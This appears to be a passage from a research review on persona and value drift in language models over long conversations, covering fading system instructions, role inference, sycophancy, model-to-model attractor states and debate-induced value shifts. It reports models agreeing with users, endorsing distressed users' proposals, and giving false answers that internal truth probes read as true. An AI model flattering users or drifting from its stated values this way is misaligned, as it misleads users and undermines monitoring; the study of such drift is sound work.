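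The table shows how far two Llama 3.1 models moved between the first and last turn. Positive numbers mean movement back towards the model's original leaning, against the push.

| Source of the push | Power, 8B | Power, 70B | Security, 8B | Security, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User only | 0.18 | −0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| User and opening instruction | 1.15 | 0.94 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| User and altered activity at every turn | −0.13 | −0.44 | −0.48 | −0.14 |

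When the models were given an instruction at the start of the conversation, they moved back towards their own leaning even though the user kept pushing the other way. The instruction's fading influence can explain this, but agreement with the user can't, because it would have moved them in the opposite direction. When the researchers instead altered the model's internal activity at every turn, so that the influence couldn't fade, the return disappeared. The pattern was less clear in the third model, Qwen3 14B, which moved a good deal even without any push.

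Fading of the opening instruction can't be the full explanation, however. Lu and colleagues gave their models no opening instruction, and the models still left the Assistant's range. The coding sessions were compared with filler of equal length, so length doesn't explain the difference either.

### Does the model infer a different speaker?

The mathematics of prediction suggests a second cause. The conversation so far is evidence about who is speaking, and weak evidence adds up. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 99 per cent that its replies come from the ordinary Assistant and 1 per cent that they come from a mystic. If each exchange is twice as likely to occur with the mystic as with the Assistant, the Assistant's probability falls to 44 per cent after seven exchanges, even though no single exchange was strong evidence.

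In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity that separated true from false answers to simple questions. Then they showed Gemma a ready-made conversation in which a model talks about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions, and finally calls itself a god. Gemma's accuracy on questions about that subject fell from 78 per cent to zero, and the false answers were now on the "true" side of the direction. Its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

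Several variations favour the explanation that Gemma infers a role from the conversation. Conversations in which another model had written Gemma's turns had much the same effect as ones Gemma had written itself. When a script had two models argue over whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. Fading would produce a gradual change, and agreement would produce movement towards the other side, so neither explains the flips. A science-fiction story that the user had openly requested had much less effect, perhaps because writing a story about a conscious machine is weak evidence of being one.

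Models seem to keep re-estimating which role the current moment calls for, since they flip quickly and the latest message had a large influence on them in the Assistant Axis experiments. If they were inferring the character of one fixed speaker, early messages would keep their weight and a single new turn could not undo them. The evidence about the latest message is imperfect, because that message usually resembles the ones before it and its influence is hard to separate from theirs.

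If the direction for truth can reverse during a conversation, the Assistant Axis or the probe that Liscio and colleagues used might also measure something different by the end of a conversation than it did at the beginning.

### The pull of a partner

A third possible cause is a tendency to agree with the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Giving a model a stored profile of the user increased agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. Explanations of political topics moved towards the user's outlook only when the model could infer it.

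Agreement is a poor explanation for the shift in coding sessions, because a log from somebody else's project contains few opinions to agree with. It is more plausible in therapy-like conversations, where models often endorsed whatever a distressed user proposed.

Two models talking to each other can influence each other even with no human user to please. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both debaters were copies of the same model, their last replies fell in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. In the best-known example, Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4 talking freely moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols in about nine conversations out of ten. One suggested explanation is that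 each copy responds to the other's enthusiasm with slightly more of its own.

When different models debated, their last replies were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about 27 per cent of the way towards where its partners usually ended up, whereas GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 per cent. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

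The models' opinions didn't converge as consistently as their style. Ko and Geiping asked each model for its position after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality, some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it, and Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive. If a general tendency to agree had caused these changes, positions should have converged along with style.

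On the whole, the fading influence of assigned instructions best explains why a model stops following them. Changes that appear without any instruction, or that follow the part the model is playing, are best explained by the model inferring a role from the conversation. When the user has a clear view, the model's tendency to agree with the user adds to both effects.

### Do the values change?

A few researchers have asked models moral and political questions before and after long exchanges. Geng, Chen and colleagues (*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, 2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds, or read long political texts. They also gave the models tasks where choosing a tool implied a position. The table gives the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

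| Model | Answers after debate | Actions after debate | Answers after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

When one model tried to persuade another, the other's stated views changed in the first few rounds, while its actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. Checking only the views a model states could therefore miss part of the effect.

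These are the most direct signs that expressed values can change, but the debates were a severe test. The researchers chose safety questions on which models disagreed, and each debater had to take a side, so some may have stayed in that role afterwards. A model that changes its view after hearing a good argument may also be reasoning well. The smaller figures could be partly noise, since models sometimes change an answer when asked the same question again.

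Ordinary conversation may have less effect. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people value profiles from the World Values Survey and let them talk repeatedly. Even by the stricter of two criteria, at most 6.4 per cent drifted. But the study compared each simulated person's first two conversations with their complete history, which includes those two, so it would understate a change that came late.

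If a model's values really changed during a conversation but still fitted together at each stage, they would be unstable rather than incoherent. Drift that follows the topic so predictably suggests that the model has learned other characters, perhaps with their own values, as the theory of fragments predicts. But we would see the same drift if one character with constant values spoke gently to distressed users and speculatively to philosophers.

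To decide between these, researchers could ask a model about the dying patient, the vet and the teacher, then ask again after a long conversation about grief, philosophy or code that contains no arguments about honesty. If the model became gentler in tone but still recommended the truth, only its style would have drifted. If it recommended kind falsehoods in all three cases after talking about grief, and switched back after some questions about code, that would be good evidence of a second set of values. Lu and colleagues ran conversations like this but didn't measure values. Geng and colleagues did measure values, but mainly after exposing the models to arguments or texts about the questions themselves.
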